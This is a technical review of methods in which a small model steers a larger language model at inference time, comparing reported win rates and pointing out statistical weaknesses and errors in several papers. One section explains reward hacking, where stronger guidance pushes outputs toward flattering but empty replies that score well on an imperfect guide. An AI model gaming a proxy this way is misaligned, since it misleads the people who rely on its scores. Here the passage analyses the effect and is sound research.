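*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* reports results for two pairs. In one, a Llama aligner with 1 billion parameters steers the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In the other, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 aligner steers the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. (The description of the set-up gives the Llama aligner 3 billion parameters, but the results tables list 1 billion.)

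Before the supervised tests, the large models had a short "warm-up" on a few thousand examples, which taught them the special tokens of a chat format and when to end an answer. The aligners then trained on about 120,000 UltraChat conversations or on TL;DR, a dataset of 130,000 forum posts with summaries. The tests compared the steered models with the large model fine-tuned on the same data, a fine-tuned model of the aligner's size, and Aligner, the separate system that rewrites a finished answer.

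Models trained on UltraChat answered the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the reference. Models trained on TL;DR summarised 300 posts, with the dataset's own summaries as the reference. Each cell below gives the length-controlled win rate in percent, first with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and then with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

| System | UltraChat, Llama | UltraChat, Qwen | TL;DR, Llama | TL;DR, Qwen |
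|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model after warm-up | 7.72 / 5.06 | 12.45 / 10.42 | 65.72 / 60.71 | 59.76 / 53.11 |
| Small model, fine-tuned | 1.40 / 1.77 | 11.65 / 8.88 | 39.32 / 37.18 | 57.03 / 48.36 |
| Large model, then rewriting | 2.49 / 2.34 | 12.78 / 8.08 | 47.66 / 44.37 | 58.19 / 53.85 |
| Large model, steered | 8.33 / 6.46 | 15.41 / 12.32 | 70.19 / 65.11 | 61.87 / 57.76 |
| Large model, fine-tuned | 8.64 / 6.81 | 17.50 / 12.87 | 70.09 / 64.12 | 66.89 / 58.64 |
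| Fine-tuned, then rewriting | 2.82 / 2.41 | 9.31 / 7.09 | 45.36 / 40.60 | 56.48 / 61.82 |
| Fine-tuned and steered | 10.57 / 7.32 | 17.86 / 12.88 | 71.80 / 66.11 | 71.56 / 64.91 |
| Share of the gap recovered | 66% / 80% | 59% / 78% | 102% / 129% | 30% / 84% |

Steering beat both the warmed-up large model and the small fine-tuned model on both datasets, with both judges. The paper reports an average gain of 20.0% on UltraChat, but this is relative. For example, a rise in win rate from 7.72% to 8.33% is a relative gain of 7.9% but only 0.61 percentage points. Averaged over both pairs, both judges, and raw and length-controlled win rates, the rise is 1.3 points. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 8% has a standard error of about one point, so the Llama result under GPT-4 is weak evidence by itself. The 7.0% gain reported for TL;DR is also relative and corresponds to 3.7 points.

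The recovered shares above 100% don't show that steering is better than fine-tuning. In the 129% case, fine-tuning raised the large model's score by only 3.41 points, little more than one standard error for 300 posts. The choice of judge also matters for the Qwen pair on TL;DR, where the share is 30% under one and 84% under the other.

With the Llama models, rewriting did much worse than steering. The paper attributes this to the small model's tendency to repeat itself and its trouble with long contexts. A rewriter has to produce the whole answer, so its fluency limits the result, whereas in steering the large model still supplies the candidate tokens.

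The aligner also raised the scores of large models that had already been fine-tuned on the same data, although by as little as 0.01 points in one case. Fine-tuning should have left the aligner little to correct, so some of the gain probably comes from something else, such as sharpening.

### The Residual Alignment Model on preferences

Before the preference test on Anthropic-HH, the large models had supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's chosen answers. DPO on the large model shows what direct preference training can achieve. The test compared the models' answers to 300 prompts with the dataset's chosen answers. The judges and the order of the scores are the same as before.

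| System | Helpfulness, Llama | Helpfulness, Qwen | Harmlessness, Llama | Harmlessness, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, fine-tuned | 58.59 / 57.70 | 61.50 / 57.31 | 65.31 / 66.63 | 60.99 / 67.12 |
| Small model, DPO | 56.09 / 57.40 | 62.79 / 61.15 | 60.44 / 59.79 | 60.27 / 65.35 |
| Fine-tuned, then rewriting | 50.51 / 47.77 | 60.44 / 57.45 | 48.85 / 64.75 | 58.92 / 64.94 |
| Fine-tuned and steered | 61.07 / 59.96 | 64.83 / 64.60 | 66.67 / 67.63 | 67.89 / 69.66 |
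| Large model, DPO | 68.03 / 69.91 | 74.53 / 72.12 | 73.06 / 78.36 | 71.41 / 76.43 |
| DPO, then rewriting | 55.31 / 52.07 | 60.06 / 59.08 | 70.12 / 70.37 | 62.30 / 66.36 |
| DPO and steered | 72.22 / 71.01 | 75.39 / 74.49 | 79.89 / 79.18 | 74.76 / 78.10 |
| Share of the DPO gain recovered | 26% / 19% | 26% / 49% | 18% / 9% | 66% / 27% |

On helpfulness under the Qwen judge, the steered 14-billion-parameter model scored 64.60. The two models it combines scored 57.31 and 61.15 on their own, and direct DPO scored 72.12, so steering recovered about 49% of the gap between the lower of those two scores and direct DPO. The Llama pair recovered about 19%. The average across all eight comparisons is 30%, far below what the supervised results might suggest. Preference learning seems to be harder for this method than supervised learning, or at least direct training has more to offer there.

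The steered model again beats both of the models it combines in every column, but sometimes only narrowly. Without the length correction, GPT-4 gives the Qwen pair 63.90% on helpfulness and the small DPO model 63.77%. A developer could therefore get nearly the same raw score by running the 3-billion-parameter model alone, with less than a fifth of the computation.

With 300 prompts, the standard error of a single score is close to three points. If the errors in the three scores used to calculate the 49% figure were independent, its standard error would be more than 20 percentage points. The true standard error is probably smaller because all the systems answered the same prompts, but the difference between 19% and 49% is still weak evidence of which model family is easier to steer. The gains are consistently in the same direction, which is better evidence than the size of any single gain,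 although the two judges' verdicts are not independent because they scored the same systems.

Adding the aligner to a large model already trained with DPO raised its score in all eight cases. The paper reports average relative gains, as scored by GPT-4, of 9.2% for Llama and 5.0% for Qwen, but these figures match the harmlessness results alone. Including helpfulness lowers them to 7.6% and 3.0%.

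Rewriting made most scores worse here too. The paper's explanation is that Aligner learned to correct rejected answers, but in the test it received the large model's own drafts, which were often better.

### Aligner size and Controlled Decoding

The paper tested aligners from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Larger aligners gave better results, but the average growth rates were only 2.4% for Llama and 2.1% for Qwen. If the aligner contributed knowledge or reasoning, a larger one should have helped considerably. The paper concludes that a small aligner is enough in practice.

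A less favourable reading is that most of the effect comes from something even a very small model can provide, such as tone or a sharpening of the large model's distribution. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of aligner size, because only aligners below 7 billion parameters use the gate that ignores the aligner when its distribution differs too much from the large model's.

The paper also compares its 1-billion-parameter Llama aligner with a prefix scorer of the same size from Controlled Decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues that predicts the reward of an unfinished answer. In this comparison, the aligner's helpfulness scores are listed as 65.11% length-controlled and 52.13% raw. These are almost certainly a copying error, because they match its TL;DR scores exactly and conflict with the 59.96% and 58.96% in the main table. The text also names GPT-4 as the judge, although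 the scores match those of the Qwen judge in the main tables.

The table below uses the helpfulness entry from the main table. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, the raw win rate and the average answer length.

| System | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 60.71 / 49.02 / 115 | 57.70 / 56.60 / 230 | 66.63 / 64.88 / 134 |
| With Controlled Decoding | 61.89 / 52.90 / 126 | 58.08 / 59.25 / 310 | 67.00 / 66.73 / 164 |
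| With the residual aligner | 65.11 / 52.13 / 112 | 59.96 / 58.96 / 247 | 67.63 / 65.79 / 129 |

With this correction, the aligner's lead on helpfulness shrinks from seven points to less than two, so the paper's claim of a much stronger result on that task no longer holds. The aligner leads on all three tasks after the length correction, but Controlled Decoding has slightly higher raw win rates on all three. Its answers were also longer, by about a third on helpfulness. Only the 3.2-point difference on TL;DR exceeds the standard error of a single score.

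### GenARM against other ways of using a reward

Xu and colleagues first tested GenARM with an aligner as large as the model it steered. Both models started from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama, fine-tuned on the chosen answers in Anthropic-HH. They set the guidance weight to 1, and GPT-4 compared answers of up to 128 tokens for each of 300 prompts.

Besides DPO, the competing methods included three that use a conventional reward model during generation. ARGS scores the unfinished text after each candidate token. Transfer-Q extends each of ten candidate tokens by 20 tokens before scoring. CARDS generates and scores short segments, and regenerates any that score badly. The last column gives the time each method took to generate 128 tokens on one graphics processor, which was 7.28 seconds for GenARM.

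| Opponent | GenARM wins (%) | Ties (%) | Opponent wins (%) | Opponent's time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.0 | 6.9 | 45.1 | – |
| ARGS | 65.3 | 8.2 | 26.4 | 7.74 |
| Transfer-Q | 66.2 | 5.9 | 27.9 | 130.53 |
| CARDS | 54.7 | 5.2 | 40.1 | 87.09 |

GenARM's result against DPO is a draw, given the number of prompts. The paper's error margins are all below 0.6 points, which is too small to include the variation from randomly choosing prompts. GenARM's leads over ARGS and Transfer-Q are far too large to be due to chance. GenARM was also about 18 times as fast as Transfer-Q and 12 times as fast as CARDS, because its reward model scores every possible next token in one run. DPO needs no extra computation after training, since only one model runs.

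### A 7-billion-parameter guide for a 70-billion-parameter model

For the weak-to-strong test, Xu and colleagues used Tulu 2, a family of open models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each size comes with supervised fine-tuning alone or with DPO added, so steering can be compared directly with DPO. They trained one 7-billion-parameter aligner on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and used it to steer the supervised version at all three sizes. ARGS and best-of-16, which keeps the highest-scoring of 16 complete answers, used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The team compressed the weights of the 70-billion-parameter models to save memory.

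Win rates on AlpacaEval were measured against the supervised 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2. GenARM scored higher than the unsteered model, ARGS and best-of-16 at every model size. It beat DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it recovered more than 70% of the gain from DPO in both raw and length-controlled win rates.

When Xu and colleagues used GPT-4's answers as the reference instead, the recovered share fell to just over 60% with the length correction and 50% without it. The systems were the same, so the drop comes from the change of reference. Win rates aren't proportional to quality. Suppose the large model's answers have a reward of 0 without tuning, 1 with steering and 2 with direct tuning, so steering achieves half the gain. Against a reference with a reward of 0, the Bradley–Terry formula gives win rates of 50%, 73% and 88%, so the recovered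 share is 61%. Against a reference with a reward of 3, the win rates are 5%, 12% and 27%, and the share is only 32%. A weak reference makes a partial improvement look more complete, and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 is a weak reference for a 70-billion-parameter model.

The choice of reference also changes the comparison with best-of-16. Against GPT-4, best-of-16 had a higher length-controlled win rate than both GenARM and the 70-billion-parameter DPO model, though GenARM had a higher raw win rate than best-of-16. Xu and colleagues explain that best-of-16 wrote much shorter answers than GPT-4, which raised its length-controlled win rate. When the judge compared the two methods' answers directly, GenARM won at every size on both measures.

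The direct comparison seems the better guide here, because the length correction is least reliable for a model whose answers are nearly all shorter than the reference's. But best-of-16 is still a strong alternative for getting the most from a large model regardless of computation. GenARM's clearer advantage is that the large model generates one answer instead of 16.

ARGS produced gibberish at its usual reward weight of 1.5, so Xu and colleagues had to lower the weight to 0.4. They suspect that its errors in scoring unfinished text do more harm in the longer answers that AlpacaEval calls for.

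This experiment doesn't include a score for the aligner on its own. The nearest substitute is the 7-billion-parameter DPO model, which was trained from the same starting point on a version of the same preference data. At that size, the steered model was better than the DPO model.

### Rewards for selected tokens

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, also multiply the two models' probabilities but train the small model differently. They prompt a model once to be helpful and once to be lazy, and find the tokens in human-ranked answers whose probabilities differ most between the two prompts. Only these tokens get rewards, which are positive in preferred answers and negative in rejected ones. They train a small "doctor" model on these rewards, with a loss that enforces consistency over every stretch of an answer, and then use it to steer the large model with a guidance weight of 0.8.

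The motivation is a weakness in GenARM's training signal. Each preference label covers a whole answer, so the aligner has to spread credit over all the tokens, including words such as "and" that didn't affect which answer was preferred.

With 7-billion-parameter models on Anthropic-HH, GPT-4o preferred LLMdoctor's answer to DPO's in 57.8% of cases and DPO's in 35.8%. Against GenARM, the figures were 58.5% and 34.3%. In the Tulu 2 test, a 7-billion-parameter doctor steered models of up to 70 billion parameters and scored higher than DPO at every size. At 70 billion, LLMdoctor's length-controlled win rate against the small supervised model was 82.5%, and DPO's was 82.0%. That difference is well within chance for 805 prompts, so the result is better described as matching direct tuning than as beating it.

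The ablations suggest that the gain comes from how the small model is trained, since the sampling rule stayed the same. With ties counted as half a win, the full method scored 61.0% against DPO. It scored 53.2% without the consistency loss and 52.8% when simple regression replaced the whole training method, which is about the same as GenARM's 52.3% in the same tests.

Shen and colleagues also prove a "ceiling effect": as the guidance weight grows without limit, the steered model always picks the small model's most probable token. They argue that this limits earlier methods to the small model's ability but does not apply to LLMdoctor. The proof is sound, but LLMdoctor samples from the same kind of product, so the limit applies to it too. At ordinary weights, neither LLMdoctor nor the earlier methods have this ceiling, because a product can give the right token more probability than either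 model does. A more useful warning is that performance in their tests peaked at a weight of 0.8 and fell as the weight rose further.

### Choosing between drafts

Small models can also steer a large model by choosing among the texts it writes, without changing its probabilities. In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues have the large model write several short continuations at a time. They score each one by how much more probable it is under a small tuned model than under the untuned version of that small model. The method keeps the few with the highest scores, extends them, and repeats until the answers are complete.

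The score is the same ratio that proxy-tuning uses. But each small model processes finished chunks of text, so the models don't need a shared vocabulary and the large model's owner doesn't have to reveal any probabilities. However, the large model has to generate several continuations for each one the method keeps. In some of the experiments, it generates four continuations for each of four partial texts, or 16 chunks in parallel.

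On AlpacaEval, two existing 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and the supervised model it was trained from, guided larger models that already followed instructions. The small models scored only about 10% by themselves. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Large model | Alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 10.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 16.2 | 19.1 |
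| Llama 3 (8B) | 22.9 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 34.4 | 37.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

The gains are modest, between 2.9 and 4.3 points, but similar for all five models. The most striking result is for Llama 3 (70B), whose win rate was more than three times that of its guides. Small models can evidently sometimes identify a better continuation that they could not have written. The earlier tests used even smaller guides. Pairs of GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters steered Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to write positive film reviews and better summaries. In those tests, Zhou and colleagues found their search at least as effective as existing methods.

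*W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces this search with Monte Carlo tree search, which is used in game-playing programs and can return to an earlier branch if a later one scores poorly. The large model proposes continuations, the ratio from the small pair scores them, and a bonus encourages exploration where the large model is uncertain. On summarisation, this raised the average reward for Llama 3 (8B) from 1.89 to 2.19. The paper reports this as a 15.9% gain, but the zero point of such a reward is arbitrary, so the percentage means little.

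The paper's formula for choosing the final answer also seems to contain a misprint. It divides the tuned model's log-probability by the untuned model's instead of subtracting the second from the first. Log-probabilities are negative, so taking the highest quotient would favour answers that tuning had made less likely.

### Steering models that describe images

*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies GenARM's loss and sampling rule to models that answer questions about images. In this method, called TITA, the large model describes an image and several altered copies of it, then merges the descriptions of the copies into a fuller answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter aligner learns to prefer the merged answer to the large model's description of the original image.

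The main aim was to stop models from describing things that aren't in the picture. Three of the benchmarks are MMVet, a test of general ability with images; POPE, a test of whether models can tell if particular objects are present; and CHAIR, reported here as a sentence-level score, the percentage of captions that mention an absent object. Lower scores are better only for CHAIR. Each cell gives the score without steering, then with it.

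| Large model | MMVet | POPE | CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 30.5 → 39.1 | 85.9 → 91.7 | 48.8 → 20.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 35.4 → 42.3 | 85.9 → 92.6 | 48.3 → 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 61.8 → 65.0 | 91.3 → 96.1 | 37.1 → 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 (27.5B) | 52.8 → 57.3 | 88.8 → 94.7 | 41.3 → 12.5 |

The abstract reports gains of 8.6% on MMVet and 6.7% on POPE. These figures match the percentage-point gains of two different models, the smaller LLaVA model on MMVet and the larger one on POPE. The effect on invented objects is large for every model, though a model can also lower its CHAIR score by writing shorter captions that mention fewer objects.

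Steering also did slightly better than SeVa, which tunes the large model directly by applying DPO to preference pairs the model generates itself. SeVa scored 37.2 on MMVet with the smaller LLaVA model and 41.0 with the larger one. The two methods build their preference pairs differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of steering. Training took 0.4 hours for the aligner and 7.5 hours for SeVa. The aligner added 0.2 seconds to Qwen's 1.2 seconds per answer and 0.3 seconds to DeepSeek's 3.9.

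The main tables contain no score for the 1.5-billion-parameter model alone, so they don't show whether the two models together outperform each one separately. As with text, the guidance weight affected results. MMVet scores for the smaller LLaVA model rose until the weight reached 0.6, then fell. Chen and colleagues describe the signal as a ratio between the aligner and the large model, but their sampling rule simply multiplies the two models' probabilities.

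### Alignment or sharpening

A pair of models may score higher for reasons other than the aligner's alignment training. Multiplying the probabilities can sharpen the distribution or suppress mistakes that only one of the two models makes. A simple control would be to replace the aligner with the same small model before its alignment training, keeping the weight, temperatures and sampling procedure unchanged. Any gain that remains is not due to that training.

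Much of a small model's effect on a larger one can come from the probabilities the small model gave before it was tuned. In the example of the request for help with moving house, the large model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.3. The small model in the proxy-tuning example gave "No", "Sure" and "Maybe" probabilities of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) before tuning and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) afterwards. Multiplying by the untuned model's probabilities raises "Sure" to 0.563, and multiplying by the tuned model's raises it to 0.667. The untuned model therefore accounts for more than 70% of the increase.

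None of the comparisons and ablations described here for the Residual Alignment Model, GenARM, LLMdoctor and TITA includes this control, though it would be easy to run. In GenARM's test on Anthropic-HH, the aligner began as a copy of the model it steered, and the guidance weight was 1, so multiplying by the untrained aligner would be the same as running the large model alone at half its temperature. For the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2, the control would need only the public, supervised 7-billion-parameter version.

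Some results are hard to explain by sharpening, even without the control. Like proxy-tuning, weak-to-strong search and W2S-AlignTree divide by the untuned small model's probabilities, which cancels the preferences the small model had before tuning. TITA always picks the most probable token, and sharpening never changes which token that is. Multiplying the probabilities could therefore help TITA by combining two different models, but not by lowering the temperature. In LLMdoctor's ablations, changing only how the small model was trained moved the score by about eight points.

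GenARM provides indirect evidence that its aligners carry information about preferences. Its helpfulness and harmlessness aligners moved the same large model in different directions, which sharpening could not do. It is unknown how much of the 70% recovered with Tulu 2 depends on that information.

The Residual Alignment Model's gains are the most open to doubt. They are mostly small, and they barely change with the size of the aligner or the weight of the negative term in its loss. They also appear when the large model has already learned from the same data, and the steered and unsteered systems often ran at different temperatures. These findings are compatible with a real but modest alignment effect, but also with a second language model from the same family mainly concentrating the large model's probabilities on tokens that were already likely.

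## When a small model's guidance does harm

A small model can make a larger one worse. Suppose M gives the right next token a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3, while the aligner, which is unreliable on the subject, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.07 and 0.27, so after rescaling the right token has a probability of only 0.21. Averaging the two models' probabilities would give it 0.40. The wrong token leads because the aligner's odds for it are 9 to 1, while M's odds for the right one are only 7 to 3. M would have to give the right token more than 0.9 to keep it ahead. A lower guidance weight helps, but the wrong token leads at any weight above 0.39.

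### Errors at every step

The aligner acts on every token, so its mistakes recur. If an answer contains three tokens like this one, M alone gets all three right 34% of the time, while the product does so less than 1% of the time. Much smaller errors also add up. If guidance lowers the chance of a sound token from 99.9% to 99.5%, and a single bad token is enough to spoil the answer, the chance of a sound 200-token answer falls from 82% to 37%.

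*When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of decline when averaging the probabilities of two models, Qwen2.5 (7B) and InternLM3 (8B). When the models answered multiple-choice questions directly, averaging scored 69.4%, slightly better than either model alone. When they wrote out their reasoning on MATH500, a set of competition problems, averaging at every token scored 59.6%, while the single models scored 72.4% and 74.8%.

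The main cause was a mismatch between tokenisers. One model might begin the name "Sofia" with the token "So", while the other has a single token for the whole name and was rarely trained on the split form. The second model's predictions after "So" then become unreliable, and the bad tokens that follow disrupt later predictions too. Yun and colleagues therefore combined the models only where the text ended at a token boundary for both and the models did not already agree. That raised the MATH500 score to 77.6%. Models that share a tokeniser avoid this problem, but any other error the guiding model introduces can spread through the text in the same way.

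### Too much guidance

A large guidance weight can do harm even when the guide is mostly right. Suppose the large model gives a curt reply a probability of 0.6, a helpful one 0.3 and a flattering but empty one 0.1. The guide gives them 0.05, 0.35 and 0.6, so it correctly disfavours the curt reply but overrates the flattering one.

| Guidance weight | Curt | Helpful | Flattering | Average log-probability under the guide |
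|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | −2.16 |
| 1 | 0.154 | 0.538 | 0.308 | −1.18 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.495 | 0.485 | −0.83 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.168 | 0.831 | −0.60 |

The guide's score keeps rising down the table, but the helpful reply becomes less likely once the weight passes about 1.2. This is reward hacking, in which the output scores better on an imperfect measure while its real quality falls. When the two models' probabilities are multiplied, the rate at which average quality changes with the weight equals the covariance between quality and the guide's log-probability under the current distribution. Increasing the weight stops helping when that covariance reaches zero. At low weights, most of the replies the guide scores poorly are bad, so the covariance is positive. As the weight increases, those replies become rare and most of the probability is split between a helpful reply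 and a flattering one. The covariance then turns negative because the guide gives the flattering reply a higher score.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies the same effect in methods that write several responses and choose among them by a proxy reward, a stand-in for true quality. The paper compares the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Its main theorem is that, as selection gets stronger, true quality either moves in one direction or reverses direction exactly once. The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general because quality can peak more than once if good and bad responses alternate as the proxy score rises. For a product with a guidance weight, quality is guaranteed to have a single peak as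 the weight increases if quality first rises and then falls with the guide's score, as in the table.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained reward models of 44 million parameters to imitate a stronger one, AlpacaRM, whose scores they treated as the true reward. The small models then chose among responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. In several runs where a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the true reward rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. To prevent this, HedgeTune uses a sample of responses with both the small model's scores and true scores to calculate how strongly to follow the small model for the highest true quality. It needs a trustworthy score for that sample, but not during later use.

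### Calibrating the weights

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend this remedy to several models at once. SLOP stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", a product in which every model has its own exponent. For one language model and one reward, the distribution is

P(y | x) proportional to M(y | x)^a · exp( b · r(x, y) )

Ordinary guidance fixes the exponent a at 1. Here both exponents, a and b, can be adjusted, and b may be negative. The software tunes them by gradient ascent on 200 questions with known answers to make the right answers as probable as possible, then keeps them fixed.

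The first test used multiple-choice science questions with pictures. The 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-1.5 answered 63.4% correctly when it sampled and 66.1% when it always took its most probable option. Wang and colleagues paired it with an artificial reward that favoured the right option at a rate they could set. Following a faulty reward alone is no more accurate than the reward itself. With calibrated exponents, accuracy declined gradually to the model's unaided level as the reward got worse. When the reward was right less than 40% of the time, roughly the level of random guessing, calibration made the reward's exponent, b, negative, so the reward's preference for an option counted as evidence against it. Adjusting a as well as b is useful for steering because it controls sharpening separately from the guide's influence.

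The second test combined four small language models on school mathematics. One model wrote up to 200 solutions, and the weighted log-probabilities of all four, averaged per token, determined which solution was chosen. This worked well when a weaker model wrote the solutions and a stronger one helped to judge them. For example, when Gemma 3 (1B), which solved 43.7% alone, wrote the solutions, calibration gave by far the largest exponent to Phi-3.5-mini, which solved 81.5%. In the arrangement that resembles weak-to-strong guidance, where Phi-3.5-mini wrote the solutions and the three weaker models helped to judge, every method improved the result only slightly.

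Both tests avoid the difficulties of long text, because the software chose either a single-token answer or a finished solution. Calibration also sets the same exponents for all prompts. In the example where the right token has a probability of 0.7, calibration could lower the guide's weight for every token, but it could not turn the guide off for that token alone.

### When guided models score below unguided ones

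*Nudging* found that base models are unsure at most of the positions where alignment matters, and proposed guiding them only where they are unsure. The large base model writes until the probability of its most likely token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The small aligned model then supplies one word, and the large model continues. This affects about 10% of tokens. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, Llama 2 (70B) scored 58.0% with this method, 53.2% with proxy-tuning, and 48.0% with the two models averaged at every token.

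Some individual scores fell, however. The 70-billion-parameter model dropped from 78.3% to 75.9% on a set of science questions, and OLMo (7B) dropped from 15.2% to 6.0% on questions about dates, where its 1-billion-parameter guide scored 4.3% on its own.

Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tested this method more widely in *To Intervene or Not*. They used three guides of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, to steer each of three base models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, science, truthfulness and safety. The Qwen guide lowered the Qwen base model's score on all six benchmarks and had mixed results with the other base models. The Llama and Gemma guides worked about as well with base models from their own family as with those from other families. On TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions, one base model scored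 58% alone and 40% to 51% with the three guides.

Across the pairs, performance fell as the guide's share of tokens rose. The correlation was statistically significant for school mathematics, TruthfulQA and the safety benchmark XSTest, and pairs in which the guide supplied more than about 20% of tokens tended to do badly. Gan and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which a bad token from the guide lowers the base model's confidence in the next one, which triggers the guide again. Hard questions could also cause both frequent guidance and wrong answers without any loop. Either way, a developer can measure the guide's share on a small sample before running a full evaluation.

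Across nine model pairs, performance showed no significant correlation with how often the guide's chosen token was among the base model's top 50. With so few pairs, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be significant, so a moderate effect is still possible. Capping guidance at 15% of tokens hurt performance. For example, it lowered the mathematics score of Gemma guided by Qwen from 54% to 46%. A high share of guided tokens seems to be a symptom of poor guidance, and a cap removes good suggestions along with bad ones.

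Gan and colleagues' own method, BlendIn, replaces the guide's word with a blend. When the base model's top token has a probability below 0.4, the software computes

P(v | s) = α · Q(v | s) + (1 − α) · M(v | s)

and takes the most probable token. The guide's share α is its top probability divided by the sum of the two models' top probabilities, plus a tenth of the probability that M gives to the guide's top token, with a maximum of 1. This is an average, so the guide can't veto a token as it can in a product.

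However, BlendIn measures reliability by confidence, and a guide can be confident but wrong. Suppose M assigns a probability of 0.35 to the right token and 0.25 to a wrong one, while the guide assigns them 0.05 and 0.90. Then α is 0.745, and the blend assigns 0.13 to the right token and 0.73 to the wrong one. The more confident model usually determines which token is chosen. Since the rule applies only where M is unsure, the guide is often the more confident model, and the result is then the same as in *Nudging*.

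The reported improvement of up to 50% is a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 on 100 XSTest prompts, or five more correct answers. On the full test sets, BlendIn beat *Nudging* by one or two percentage points in three of nine comparisons and did not beat it in the other six. The data also contain unexplained differences. For example, the Llama-guided Gemma model scored 0.10 on the XSTest sample and 0.90 on the full set, a gap too large to come from a random choice of prompts. The evidence that guides can do harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that blending repairs that harm.

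### Steering at uncertain tokens

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, also use the large model's uncertainty, but they keep a multiplicative rule. Their guide is a value model that, like the prefix scorer in Controlled Decoding, gives each unfinished text a score V. At steered tokens, they multiply the probabilities of M's ten most likely tokens by exp(β · V), where β acts as a guidance weight. They sample all other tokens from M alone.

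The gate is the entropy of M's next-token distribution. The best threshold was usually about 1.0, the entropy of a choice among roughly 2.7 equally likely tokens. Hu and colleagues compared this gate with steering at random positions, only at the start, or where the model's attention reached far back in the text. Entropy worked best overall. When only a small share of tokens was steered, steering at the start was competitive for safety, because most of the uncertain tokens in responses to harmful requests come early, but it did less well for helpfulness.

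Steering 20–80% of tokens gave the best results in most tests. The table shows average scores from a separate reward model, where higher is better. HEx-PHI is a set of harmful requests.

| Base model | HEx-PHI: none / every token / sparse | AlpacaEval: none / every token / sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (1.7B) | −10.27 / 12.86 / 12.66 | 2.55 / 4.16 / 6.20 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 3.67 / 15.95 / 15.45 | 2.39 / 9.70 / 11.07 |
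| Llama 3.2 (3B) | −23.34 / 1.34 / 0.95 | −12.50 / 1.54 / 1.37 |

Compared with steering every token, sparse steering made all three models slightly less safe. It made the Qwen models more helpful, but not Llama. The judge comes from the same series of reward models that supplied the training signal, so it could favour both steered versions. GPT-4o, used as a second judge, still scored both far above the unsteered models on harmful requests, but its scores for sparse and full steering differed only slightly.

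Sparse steering helps most clearly when the guidance weight β is high. When Hu and colleagues steered every token and raised β, the Qwen models' AlpacaEval scores fell considerably. Sparse steering allowed stronger guidance and produced higher scores, as expected if much of the harm comes from overriding tokens that M already had right. It also worked when a 4-billion-parameter value model steered Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, often with an even smaller share of steered tokens. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their gate misses some low-entropy tokens that matter a great deal.

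### Steering when the guide is confident

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, look at the guide's uncertainty instead. Their guide, which has only 4 million parameters and comes from an earlier method called MARA, accepts or rejects each token that the large model proposes. After a rejection, it judges the large model's next candidate. Zhu and colleagues found that the guide's entropy was close to its maximum at most tokens, so many of its decisions were little better than chance.

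Their method, TUSA, computes a score from two factors:

- The guide's confidence is the KL divergence between its accept-or-reject probabilities and an even split. A 60–40 decision has a confidence of 0.02 and a 90–10 decision 0.37.
- The rarity of the proposed word, scaled from 0 to 1, depends on how few documents contain it. Words such as "the" get almost no weight.

The software multiplies the two values and lets the small model act only if the product reaches a threshold, which follows the average score of recent tokens. The small model acted at about 60% of tokens on the safety benchmark SafeRLHF and 45% on AlpacaEval.

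Zhu and colleagues compared TUSA with MARA at every token by subtracting the share of losses from the share of wins. On safety benchmarks, overall preference favoured TUSA in 14 of 15 comparisons, by up to 15.6 points. But overall preference combines helpfulness and harmlessness, and harmlessness alone fell in 9 of the 15. In the comparison with the 15.6-point gain, helpfulness rose by 36.2 points and harmlessness fell by 5.5. In another, with Mistral (7B), helpfulness rose by 28.9 points and harmlessness fell by 19.6. For a safety filter, the gain in helpfulness may not justify the loss in harmlessness. On AlpacaEval, which mostly tests helpfulness, TUSA's average lead was 4.9 points.

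Which tokens received guidance mattered, as well as how many. On the safety benchmarks, TUSA beat equally frequent guidance at random tokens by an average of 6 to 12 points. Removing the rarity factor reduced TUSA's lead over full guidance in every setting tested. However, the rarity factor will tend to make TUSA skip common words such as "not" and "sure", which can determine whether an answer is a refusal. TUSA also causes about as much delay as guidance at every token.

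### Letting the small model write only the opening

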